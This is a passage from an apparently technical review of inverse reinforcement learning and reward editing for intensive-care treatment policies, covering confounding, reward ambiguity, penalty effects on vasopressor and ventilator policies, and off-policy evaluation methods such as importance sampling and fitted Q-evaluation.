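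People may not discount future outcomes at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits people's choices better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a short delay matters much more if it starts now than if it starts in the distant future. People are also often sensitive to risk, whereas most methods assume they care only about average outcomes.

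Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild errors in the model of clinicians' behaviour can lead to very large errors in the learned reward, measured by its distance from the true reward. Their result concerns what can happen, and a particular hospital dataset may be far from the worst case. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

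### Facts missing from the record

Benac and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing measurements with an example involving two treatments. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the blood pressure readings are missing from the records, a program may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake 25% of the time, even though every decision was right.

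Benac and colleagues can't recover the missing facts, but they estimate how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to make sense. Their method has two phases:

1. The program learns an ordinary reward from the recorded variables.
2. It keeps this reward fixed and adds bonuses and penalties for particular treatments in particular kinds of state, separately for each patient. It makes these adjustments as small as it can while bringing the reward into line with the doctors' choices.

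The average size of the adjustments is the measure of missing information. In a simulator of brain tumour treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the team hid more of the patient's condition from the program. The team then used hourly MIMIC-IV records of treatment for low blood pressure, with 14 clinical variables and four treatment options:

| Information given to the program | Match with doctors, ordinary reward | Match after adjustment | Average size of adjustments |
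|---|---|---|---|
| Time and all clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Adding variables that were uninformative about the decisions hardly changed the measure, while adding informative ones more than halved it. The measure was still well above zero with every recorded variable included. This is a reason to doubt any motive inferred from such records, since doctors may have known a good deal that the database lacks.

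But the measure assumes that the doctors chose almost optimally. Two doctors who treat identical patients differently out of habit would also require adjustments. The program fits the adjustments to each patient's own treatment, so the match of about 90% doesn't show that it could predict decisions for new patients. The method also leaves the ordinary reward unchanged, so it can flag a reward as unreliable but doesn't correct it.

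### Confounding by severity

An unrecorded fact can also distort how well a treatment appears to work. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a clinic that does not record patients' risk level. Among patients in the same recorded state, those at high risk tend to receive more aggressive treatment than those at low risk, and the treatment is less likely to help them.

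In an invented example, half the patients in a critical state are at high risk. Doctors treat 80% of these patients aggressively, and 30% of those treated this way recover, compared with 10% of the rest. Doctors treat only 20% of the low-risk patients aggressively, and 80% of those recover, compared with 60% of the rest. Aggressive treatment therefore raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both groups. But if the records don't show who was at high risk, the treatment appears harmful, because overall 40% of patients treated aggressively recover, compared with 50% of the rest.

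An error in the model of how patients respond to treatment can lead a program to false conclusions about what doctors wanted. If the model wrongly predicts that a treatment is harmful, and doctors gave it to half of their patients, the program may infer that the doctors care little about recovery or that they value aggressive treatment for its own sake.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with a driver following another car. The car in front slows down, which affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars, but the data don't include this slowing. Even if the reward simply increases with distance, inverse reinforcement learning may then produce a policy that performs worse than the driver.

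Bica et al. and Chang et al. correct only for the severity that appears in the records. The simulated clinic was also used to test a correction for hidden severity, based on *proximal learning*, which uses recorded variables as indirect evidence of the hidden one. The corrected model was more accurate from the second hour on. To use this correction, a hospital would first have to find recorded variables that provide such evidence.

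### A staffing limit misread as a goal

Programs also count every listed treatment as one the doctor could have chosen. Suppose a hospital removes breathing tubes only by day, because nobody is available from 10 pm to 6 am to put a tube back if the patient struggles. If doctors remove the tube in 60% of the daytime hours in which a patient is ready, and in none of the night hours, the average over 24 hours is 40%.

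Under the noisy model with α = 1, a rate of 60% means that removing the tube is worth about 0.41 points more than waiting, while a rate of 40% means it is worth about 0.41 points less. If the reward does not account for the time of day, the program will infer that these doctors slightly prefer to keep patients on the ventilator after they are ready to breathe alone. In a hospital with night staff, a policy trained on this reward could prolong ventilation unnecessarily.

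A protocol that limits doses can have the same effect, because clinicians who follow it may appear from the records to dislike higher doses. Skalse and Abate summarise Freedman and colleagues as finding that wrong assumptions about the available options are "in some cases" catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### Clinicians who differ and clinicians who err

In Bica and colleagues' tumour example, one doctor has weights of −0.7 and −0.3, the other has the reverse, and they disagree about whether to treat the same patient. If each sees half of the patients like this one, the records show treatment half the time. A single pair of weights, −0.6 and −0.4, makes treating and not treating equally good but describes neither doctor.

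Clinicians may also treat patients differently for reasons that nobody would want in a reward. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, cite evidence that severely ill women are less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation. They propose looking for such differences in sepsis care by learning a policy from one group's treatment and comparing it with another group's. They use MIMIC-IV and records from 12 New England hospitals, and compare patients by sex, ethnicity, insurance and the guidelines in force at the time. A single reward learned from all these patients could include unequal care as if it were a goal of treatment.

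Occasional mistakes do less damage than widely shared ones, because the noisy model still finds the best policy as long as the best treatment is the most common one in every state. A mistake that most doctors share breaks this condition, and Bovenzi and colleagues' filter for unusual treatment would not remove it.

To learn doctors' goals and their typical mistakes together, a program needs some knowledge about doctors from outside the treatment records, such as the assumption that they mean well. The same records fit both a doctor who tries to help patients and usually succeeds and one who tries to harm them and usually fails. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that preferring the simplest joint explanation cannot settle such questions from a single dataset.

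### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Researchers can restrict the form of the reward, for example to a few curves. Skalse and Abate find that such restrictions leave most of their results unchanged, though very narrow ones can help. For instance, if the reward can score only one kind of transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Even then, a restriction helps only if the true reward has that form.

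Another restriction is to fix the score of one treatment in every state. Economists often give an "outside option", such as buying nothing, a score of zero. This can single out one reward, but "no treatment" is a poor zero point in septic shock. A score of zero would mean that an hour of untreated shock does the patient no harm in itself, and the program would have to account for that harm in other scores.

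Records from several hospitals can also narrow down which reward the doctors were following. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues (2021) found that multiple environments reduce the ambiguity when the reward depends only on the state and the treatment. If patients respond differently in two hospitals, fewer rewards will explain the decisions in both. But comparing hospitals wouldn't separate rewards A and B, which also depend on the next state, because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged however patients respond. The comparison also requires doctors in both hospitals to have the same goals.

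Constraints can be inferred separately from preferences. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested this on a small grid with 20 recorded routes. Half came from a traveller who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. Without labels showing which traveller took each route, their program separated the two sets of preferences and identified the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveller had happened to visit them.

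Hospital records would cause the same confusion between impossible treatments and treatments nobody needed. Shah and colleagues also consider only places no traveller visited, so one emergency tube removal at 3 am could hide the night-time limit. It may be easier to ask the hospital which treatments were available and remove the others from the program's options before it learns the reward.

### Comparing policies without a unique reward

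van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, accept that the reward is ambiguous and look for questions that have the same answer under every reward that fits. One is how much better one policy is than another by the doctors' own standards. Potential shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it cancels out when two policies are compared.

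Any reward that fits will therefore do, and they use the logarithm of the probability that doctors choose a treatment in a given state. If doctors give a vasopressor 73% of the time, giving it scores −0.31 and withholding it scores −1.31. This formula reproduces the doctors' decisions perfectly under the noisy model, but it doesn't show why they made them, because treatments score well simply for being common.

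The method also provides confidence intervals for the difference between policies, which few flexible methods for inferring rewards can do. These intervals account for the limited number of patients, but not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong. Those assumptions include that the discount factor is known and that every treatment has some chance of being given in every state. The method also assumes that anything influencing the doctor but missing from the data varies independently from one step to the next. This is doubtful in intensive care, where unrecorded severity of illness usually lasts for hours or days.

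A Bayesian method can show a range of rewards instead of one, but it also can't use the data to distinguish between two rewards that predict the same decisions. Their relative probability stays as the prior set it, so a narrow range may reflect the researchers' initial assumptions more than the records.

### Treating a learned reward as a draft

Tan and colleagues endorse treating a reward function as an imperfect observation of people's objectives, not a final specification. On this view, an inferred reward is a draft for experts to correct, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez intended theirs to be. Its ambiguity is then less serious, because the draft doesn't have to be right at the start.

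The best defence of readable rewards is that an expert can see which reward was learned. Black-box rewards inferred from decisions have all the same problems and can fit the records in even more ways, but an expert can't inspect them in the same way. Learning from comparisons avoids some of the difficulty because, as Tan and colleagues note, it doesn't need to assume that the recorded treatment was good. It can still mistake the effects of severe illness for the effects of treatment.

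A doctor who knows the hospital could recognise that a learned penalty for removing breathing tubes at night reflects a staffing limit. But a reader is less likely to question a reward curve that looks right. If the curve drops when lactate is above 2, that might reflect what doctors wanted, the fact that sicker patients have higher lactate, or the form that the researchers chose for the reward. The curve would look the same in each case, and showing it alone hides the fact that several others fitted equally well. Clinicians could judge the results more fairly if they saw a set of rewards that explain the decisions about equally well, with a warning beside each variable that treatment hardly affects.

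Readers can also reject or "correct" a reward function that works. Reward B looks perverse but leads to the right treatment in every state. If a clinician changed only its score for recovery, from −8 to +1, the best policy would be to let a stable patient's pressure fall, restore it, and let it fall again. Each two-step cycle would earn 11 points, compared with 4 for keeping the patient stable.

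## Whether editing a reward changes treatment as intended

When clinicians edit a reward to change treatment, some edits have no effect and others change treatment much more than expected. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure. A high dose of a vasopressor brings the pressure into range with a probability of 0.9, and a low dose with a probability of 0.6. The reward is 1 point for being in range, minus c points if the high dose is used, because of its side effects. Over the next step alone, the expected reward is 0.9 − c for the high dose and 0.6 for the low dose, so the high dose is better when c is below 0.3.

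| Cost of the high dose (c) | Value of high dose | Value of low dose | Recommendation | Patients in range, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | High | 90 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 | High | 90 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Low | 60 |

A clinician who raises c from 0 to 0.25 will see no change in treatment and may conclude that c has no influence. Raising it further to 0.35 is a smaller edit, but it switches every patient in that state to the low dose, and 30 more in every 100 stay out of range.

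The switch is this abrupt because the patients are all alike and the policy always picks the treatment with the highest value. If patients respond differently, the policy switches at a penalty of 0.1 for a patient whose chance of being in range is only 10 percentage points higher with the high dose, and at 0.5 for one whose chance is 50 points higher. A policy that assigns probabilities to treatments also changes more gradually. Under the formula for noisy decisions with α = 10, the probability of the high dose is 95% at a penalty of 0, 62% at 0.25 and 38% at 0.35.

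Planning further ahead moves the switching point. If getting the pressure into range now is worth another 0.5 points in later steps, the high dose gains 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 points over the low one, so the policy keeps it even with a penalty of 0.35. A clinician can read the penalty in the formula but not the switching point, because that also depends on how patients respond and on the rest of the reward.

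### A penalty on sudden dose changes

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sudden dose change affects the patient almost at once. A large drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a large rise can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Doctors therefore change the dose gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) checked whether a learned policy did the same.

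They adapted Raghu and colleagues' 2017 method, whose handwritten reward gives 15 points for survival, subtracts 15 for death, and scores changes in organ failure and lactate. They then counted the patients whose dose jumped in a single step, at least once, from zero to the highest of five levels or back. This happened to 756 of 2,160 test patients under the learned policy and to 57 under the doctors' treatment.

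The team added the change in dose since the previous step to the patient's state, so that the program could take it into account. The team also added a penalty for dose changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They put this penalty in the training loss, the error that the network learns to reduce, and left the reward unchanged.

| | Doctors | Original policy | Modified policy |
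|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump between zero and the highest dose | 2.6% | 35% | 7.87% |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated return | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The largest jumps became much rarer, as intended, though they remained three times as common as under the doctors' treatment. The modified policy also used vasopressors much less often, although the penalty applied only to sudden changes. Its estimated advantage over the doctors fell from 3.74 points to 0.91. Jia and colleagues still prefer the modified policy because it is safer, and such estimates are uncertain anyway.

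Because the team made both changes together, the results don't show how much each contributed. The penalty, as printed, may have had very little effect. It depends on which dose scores highest, and the tiny adjustments made to the network during training almost never change that, so the penalty would not guide training. Unless the team's code handled this differently, the improvement came mainly from the added information about the previous dose or from chance differences between training runs.

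The limit of 0.75 also misses a large dose change. The lowest non-zero dose level has a median of 0.04 and the highest a median of 0.786, so a jump between them is a change of 0.746. This is nearly as large as a jump from zero to the highest level, but it falls just under the limit, so the penalty doesn't apply to it and the 7.87% doesn't include it. Jia and colleagues do show that dose changes became smoother overall.

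### Penalties for four hazards

The safety review of the AI Clinician led to a more direct test, in which the team changed the reward itself. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, consulted clinical experts and the medical literature to define four hazards. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

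| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Times the condition occurred | How often clinicians made that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
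| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of excess fluid, high central venous pressure | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The team subtracted 30 points for every recorded decision that met one of these definitions, then retrained the program. They chose 30 by trial and error and describe it as "necessary and sufficient" to alter the policy. This suggests a switching point, like the one in the dose example, below which penalties would have had little effect.

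Across 984,269 decision points in the records, clinicians made a hazardous choice at 21,489 (2.2%), the original AI Clinician at 20,079 (2.0%) and the retrained version at 18,929 (1.9%). The retrained version made 1,150 fewer hazardous recommendations than the original, a reduction of 5.7%, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the four hazards. Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained version's total is 12% below the clinicians', but the original's was already more than 6% below.

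One possible reason is that the penalty was too small relative to the reward for survival. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, the 30-point penalty was equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The program would still make a hazardous choice if it estimated that the choice improved survival by more than that. Such estimates could easily be wrong. The team found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with little organ failure and low lactate, who were likely to do better anyway. Withholding treatment may therefore look safer in the records than it is.

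Grouping patients can also dilute a penalty. Suppose the retrained policy, like the original, recommended one treatment for each group of similar patients, and that in one group 10 of every 100 untreated patients had a mean pressure below 55. Only those 10 would incur the 30-point penalty, so withholding treatment would lower the group's average reward by 3 points. The policy might then continue to withhold treatment from the whole group.

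The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues think this may have been a response to the penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated. But any dose avoids that penalty, even one too small to help, so the number of hazardous choices can fall even if some of these patients don't receive adequate treatment.

The estimated return was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the program safer without significantly compromising its performance, but only the retrained policy's estimate includes the new penalties. Ignoring discounting, the drop of 9.5 points could come from one penalty for every three patients and no additional deaths, or equally from about five additional deaths per 100 patients and no penalties. An estimate of 99.5 also implies that almost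 every patient would survive, which is hard to believe.

Some of the hazardous choices were probably deliberate. When a patient has bleeding around the brain, for example, doctors may raise blood pressure well above normal to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. The data also included some dying patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat their low blood pressure. A penalty that applies to every patient discourages these decisions too.

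Both programs had handwritten rewards. The AI Clinician study shows that added penalties can change a policy in the intended direction, at least slightly. It doesn't show how a policy would respond if a clinician reshaped a curve in a reward learned from records.

### Edits with small, surprising or harmful effects

Sometimes editing a reward has the expected effect. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) simulated early drug trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The reward for the program that chose doses included a small penalty for serious toxic reactions. Removing the penalty raised the average number of these reactions from 6.5 to between 9.1 and 9.8. The program also found the right dose slightly more often, in about 60% of trials instead of 56%, because it tried higher doses more readily. This is an easy case for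 a penalty, since toxicity depends closely on the dose and the program can be trained on as many simulated patients as it needs.

Replacing the whole reward may barely change treatment. Zhang and colleagues' three policies for treating low blood pressure were largely similar despite having different rewards. In such a system, editing one weight in the reward could easily have no visible effect on treatment.

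Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, tested several reward edits on simulated patients. They trained seven algorithms to choose the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's breathing rate. A run succeeded when the patient met the criteria for removing the breathing tube for six hours in a row. The simulator predicted each next hour by finding the 100 most similar recorded cases, keeping those with the same ventilator settings and averaging what had happened to those patients. If none of the 100 matched, it labelled the choice anomalous and ended the run.

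The standard reward gave up to 1 point an hour for vital signs in range and subtracted 1 point for every hour on the ventilator. It gave 10 points for success and subtracted 10 for failure, with another 10 off for an anomalous choice. It also had small penalties for abrupt changes in vital signs or settings. Chang and Kuo compared it with four edited versions:

| Edit | Reported effect in the sickest patients, or overall |
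|---|---|
| Remove the penalty for abrupt changes in settings | One algorithm met the criteria after 16.29 hours instead of 16.46 |
| Remove the hourly scores for vital signs | Another met them after 16.19 hours instead of 19.92 |
| Raise the reward for success from 10 to 100, and the penalty for failure equally | A third met them after 15.99 hours instead of 17.15, but anomalous choices increased and success became less common |
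| Remove the reward for success and the penalty for failure | Some algorithms used a wider variety of settings |

Removing the penalty for abrupt changes in settings saved that algorithm about ten minutes. The penalty applied only when a setting moved by more than four levels at once, so it may rarely have affected a decision. A doctor who read the penalty and approved of it could overestimate how much protection it gave.

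The effect of removing the hourly scores is less certain than it looks. The comparison uses 19.92 hours for the standard reward, but the main results give 17.20 hours for the same algorithm and category of patients. The edit saved almost four hours compared with the first figure, but only one compared with the second. For patients from other hospitals, the comparison gives 18.6 hours for the edited reward and 23.41 for the standard one, but the main results give 18.01 for the standard reward, which would make the edited version slightly slower.

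After the reward for success was increased, some of the algorithms became faster but failed more often. A program that maximised the new reward perfectly should have taken fewer risks to save time. Before the edit, success and failure differed by 20 points and each hour on the ventilator subtracted up to about a point, so saving an hour could justify a success rate up to about 5 percentage points lower. After the edit, the difference was 200 points and saving an hour could justify a drop of only about half a percentage point. Chang and Kuo describe the result as a trade-off between aggressive treatment and safety, but the new formula gives safety more weight than the old one did, so the algorithms' training is a more likely cause than the goal itself.

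An edit can worsen the outcome it is meant to improve. In *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, Liu (2026) trained a program to prescribe antibiotics on a ward with 200 places over 30 days. The reward favored curing patients and penalized resistant bacteria, cost and side effects. Under the learned policy, the average resistant share of bacteria was 48.24% and the cure rate was 48.18%, compared with 62.63% and 32.85% under random prescribing. But when Liu tried different penalties for resistance, the policy trained with the highest penalty ended with more resistance and cured fewer patients than the others.

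Prescribing affects resistance partly through later infections, so this penalty works through a long chain of events. A heavy penalty may have discouraged drugs that cure patients, leaving them infected and able to infect others for longer. If so, lowering the penalty would be sensible. The training may also have failed to find a good policy for that reward, which would call for better training. The result comes from one simulation that Liu has not validated against hospital data, but it shows that increasing a penalty doesn't always reduce what it penalises.

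### Why the effects are hard to predict

Even a large penalty can have little influence on a policy if the harm comes late. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 20-point penalty for kidney failure counts for only about 2.4 points in the choice of a treatment that causes the failure 20 steps later. If the records end before the kidneys fail, the program never encounters the penalty.

Sparse data make the switching point uncertain. In the dose example, the 0.9 probability might come from only 10 patients, 9 of whom reached the target range. If one more had stayed out of range, the estimate would be 0.8, and the policy would switch at a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A penalty of 0.25 would then change everyone's treatment. An edit may also move the policy from common treatments to ones doctors rarely gave, where the estimates are worst. Chang and Kuo's simulator had 368,169 recorded examples for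 an estimated 50 trillion possible patient observations.

The effect of an edit also depends on how well the policy is trained. A policy may fail to respond to a good edit because the algorithm hasn't found the best treatment under the new reward. Better training can also make an error in the reward more harmful. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained programs of varying ability on flawed rewards, in tasks that included giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Across the tasks, the more capable programs often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the one the researchers cared about. An edit that seems safe with one algorithm may therefore need retesting when the team switches to a stronger one.

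Finally, replanning for an edited reward can reuse the model that predicts patients' responses only if that model predicts everything the new reward scores. This may be why the model trained only for policy in *POPCORN* did badly once the reward penalised lactate, since its training didn't require it to represent differences between patients that didn't matter under the old reward.

Suppose a high vasopressor dose raises blood pressure equally in two kinds of patient, but lowers lactate by 2 in one kind and raises it by 2 in the other. A patient model fitted for a reward based on blood pressure can group them together without predicting that reward less accurately. If the two kinds are equally common, the model will predict no average change in lactate. A clinician who then adds a lactate penalty will see no change in treatment, although half the patients should perhaps receive a lower dose.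 Increasing the penalty won't help, because the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of patient. The team has to refit it to predict lactate before replanning.

### Showing what an edit does to treatment

A clinician can't judge an edit from the formula and policy-wide totals alone. The drop of 1,150 in the AI Clinician's hazardous recommendations is a net figure. The edit could have removed 1,150 and added none, or removed 3,000 and added 1,850 in other patients. The totals would be identical, but a clinician would probably approve the first policy more readily.

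The software should therefore compare the old and new recommendations patient by patient, then group the changes. Suppose 1,000 patients in the dose example fall into three groups. The high dose brings 90% of each group into range, and the groups differ in how well the low dose works. Raising the cost from 0.25 to 0.35 would have these effects:

| Response to the low dose | Patients | Dose before | Dose after | Predicted number in range | Cost at which the dose switches |
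|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% reach the range | 200 | High | High | 180, unchanged | 0.5 |
| 60% reach the range | 500 | High | Low | 450 before, 300 after | 0.3 |
| 80% reach the range | 300 | Low | Low | 240, unchanged | 0.1 |

With the edit, 500 fewer patients get the high dose, but 150 more have a blood pressure outside the range. A clinician can judge this trade-off much more easily from these counts than from a screen that shows only that a penalty has risen from 0.25 to 0.35. The last column shows that a small further increase would change nothing, but a penalty above 0.5 would also take the high dose away from the patients who need it most.

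Zhao wants researchers to treat sensitivity to the reward's definition as a primary analysis. Someone editing a reward would therefore replan with several sizes of the same penalty before choosing one. In Liu's ward, a clinician who saw only the result at the highest penalty might have raised the penalty again to reduce resistance, but comparing results across penalties would have pointed towards a lower one.

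## How an edited reward can be checked without treating patients

A policy may give bad advice after an edit because the reward describes the wrong goal, or because the program found a poor way of reaching the right goal. The usual checks on past records can detect only the second fault.

| Check | Can it reveal a poor policy for the given goal? | Can it reveal a wrong goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the policy's return from records, using its own reward | Yes, if doctors often gave similar treatment | No |
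| Estimate an outcome that the reward leaves out | Partly | Yes, if someone thinks of that outcome |
| Measure the distance between two rewards | No | Only if experts already trust one of them |
| Score the policy again with different weights | Yes | Only a wrong balance between outcomes already in the reward |
| Have clinicians read the recommendations | Yes | Sometimes |
| Run the policy in a simulator | Yes, if the simulator is accurate | Yes, for outcomes that it predicts and the reward omits |
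| Run the program silently beside doctors | Partly | Sometimes, when doctors can explain why they disagree |
| Run a randomised trial | Yes | Yes, for the outcomes it measures |

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a policy's value as a weighted average of past patients' returns. It calculates each patient's weight in two steps:

1. For each decision in a patient's record, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it.
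2. Multiply these ratios over the patient's whole course. The result, ρ, is the patient's weight.

If doctors chose a dose 20% of the time and the new policy would choose it 60% of the time, the ratio is 3. Two such decisions give the patient a weight of 9.

The method becomes unreliable when the policy departs from common practice. Suppose doctors chose a certain dose 10% of the time, and the new policy always chooses it for five decisions in a row. About 1 record in 100,000 will match the policy on all five, so a dataset of 20,000 patients will contain 0.2 matches on average. There is an 82% chance of no match at all, which makes the estimated return zero. A single match would have a weight of 100,000, and the estimate would be five times that patient's return. If that patient survived and survival earns 100 points, the estimate would be 500, which no patient can reach.

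Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients keeps the estimate within the range of possible returns. But if only one patient's treatment matches the policy being evaluated, the estimate is that patient's return.

Another version, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. In the example, about 2,000 patients match at the first decision, then 200, 20, 2 and 0.2. This helps with early rewards, but not with a reward for survival at the end.

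The *effective sample size* shows how few patients an estimate really depends on:

N_eff = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_N)² / (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_N²)

Four patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. If their weights are 8, 1, 1 and 0, the size is 100/66, or about 1.5.

Shorter time steps make the problem worse. If doctors choose the policy's treatment 90% of the time, about 15% of patients receive that treatment at every four-hourly decision over 72 hours. With hourly decisions, only 1 in 2,000 do.

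The probabilities of the doctors' choices are also estimates. If a model estimates that doctors chose a treatment 5% of the time when they chose it 10% of the time, the ratio is twice as large as it should be, and after five such decisions the weight is 32 times as large as it should be. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) studies how to get these probabilities right, using sepsis treatment with 25 possible dose combinations of two drugs as a case study.

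Because the weights depend on the policy and not on the reward, they can also be used to estimate how many patients would need dialysis under the new policy, even if the reward ignores dialysis. This estimate can reveal that the reward has the wrong goal, but only if someone thinks to check dialysis and the records contain enough treatment similar to what the new policy would choose.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

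Fitted Q-evaluation does not need patients whose whole course matches the policy. It builds up an estimate of Q(s, a), the return from giving treatment *a* in state *s* and then following the new policy:

1. Set Q to zero for every state and treatment.
2. For each recorded step, add the reward to the discounted Q of the treatment that the new policy would choose in the next state. This sum is the step's target.
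3. Fit a model that predicts the targets from the state and the treatment.
4. Use this model as the new Q, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
5. Average Q over patients' first states, using the treatments that the new policy would choose there.

Suppose a patient received a high dose, with a reward of −0.2, and then reached a state where the new policy would give a low dose. If Q for that low dose is currently 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34. The target doesn't depend on which treatment the doctor actually gave next.

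At each decision, 20,000 patients now supply about 2,000 examples of the dose that doctors chose 10% of the time. But the patients who received that dose may differ from those to whom the policy would give it. The model then has to extrapolate, and errors in its estimates for later states carry over into those for earlier ones. After an edit, the team must repeat the whole calculation, because the rewards are part of the targets the model is fitted to.

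The two methods can give very different estimates. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026), weighted importance sampling estimated a return of 9.18 for the learned policy and 8.60 for the doctors. Fitted Q-evaluation gave 18.42 and 17.76 respectively, and a third method, labelled WDR, gave 17.80 and 17.50.

All three methods give the learned policy a higher return than the doctors' own treatment, but their estimates for the doctors' treatment differ by a factor of about two, even though a simple average of the records should give that figure. Unless the methods used different scales, at least one estimate is far off, and the policy's lead of 0.3 to 0.66 points is small compared with the disagreement. Zhao thinks researchers should report such disagreement as a result. Agreement is less informative than it seems,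 because all the methods use the same records and the same unrecorded confounders can bias them all.

### Rewards that the records can assess

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020) looked for rewards whose policies can be evaluated with confidence from the records. Most evaluation instead starts with a reward and estimates how good the resulting policy is.

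Their reward is a weighted sum of features, so a policy's value is

V = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_kμ_k

Each w is a weight, and each μ is the average discounted total of one feature under the policy, such as hours on a ventilator. The team estimated these totals with per-decision importance sampling. A set of weights is *admissible* if the best policy for it meets two conditions:

- *Consistent*: the doctors' value divided by the policy's value lies between 1/Δc and Δc.
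- *Evaluable*: a cautious lower bound on the policy's value is at least (1 − Δe) times the estimate itself.

The researchers choose both limits. If Δc = 1.8 and the doctors' treatment has a value of 10, the policy's value must be between about 5.6 and 18. If Δe = 0.4 and the policy's estimated value is 15, the lower bound must be at least 9. The lower bound falls when the patients' weighted returns vary widely or there are few patients.

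A clinician can propose weights, and the program searches for the nearest admissible ones. It computes a policy for the proposed weights and tests both conditions. If a test fails, the program rules out a region of possible weights and moves to the closest point outside it. It repeats this with small random changes and averages the results.

The team tried this in a simulator of HIV treatment, where the true reward increased with immune cells (weight 0.5) and decreased with virus (0.1) and drug use (0.4). Starting from equal weights of a third each, the program arrived at 0.57 for immune cells, 0.11 for virus and 0.32 for drugs, with the right signs. When it started from a reward for immune cells alone, it added small penalties for virus and drugs.

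This works because the simulated expert had learned from the true reward, so staying close to the expert's performance moved the weights towards that reward. But the conditions alone don't identify the right goal. When the team tightened the limits until only three sets of weights remained, two rewarded drug use and one penalised it.

### The ventilator experiment

For the clinical experiment, Prasad's team used 6,883 MIMIC-III admissions of patients who had been on a ventilator and later left hospital alive. Each hour, the program chose whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator. The reward penalized more than 48 hours of ventilation, reinserting the breathing tube, and abnormal measurements while off the ventilator. The team trained policies on 3,000 admissions and kept the other 3,883 for testing.

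With Δc = 1.8 and Δe = 0.4, the admissible weights clustered where the duration penalty had a large negative weight, which turns it into a bonus for longer ventilation. Prasad and colleagues had expected a bias in this direction, because doctors tend to be cautious about taking patients off. The program then adjusted four simple rewards:

| Starting reward | Adjusted weights (duration, tube back in, abnormal measurements) | Effective sample before | Effective sample after |
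|---|---|---|---|
| Duration penalty only | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 8 | 14 |
| Penalty for putting the tube back in only | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 | 304 | 352 |
| Penalty for abnormal measurements only | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 | 32 | 37 |
| All three penalties equally | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 16 | 33 |

The effective sample grew every time, but three of the four adjusted rewards still had fewer than 40 effective patients. In the first row, the adjustment seems sensible because it adds some penalty for taking patients off the ventilator too early. In the third row, the weight of −0.21 turns a penalty into a bonus for removing a tube that later has to go back in. A clinician would reject that immediately, even though the adjusted reward can be assessed slightly better from the records than the original.

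The reward that started with the largest effective sample size penalised only putting the breathing tube back in. A policy can avoid that penalty by never taking anyone off the ventilator, so a large effective sample size does not show that the reward's goal is sensible.

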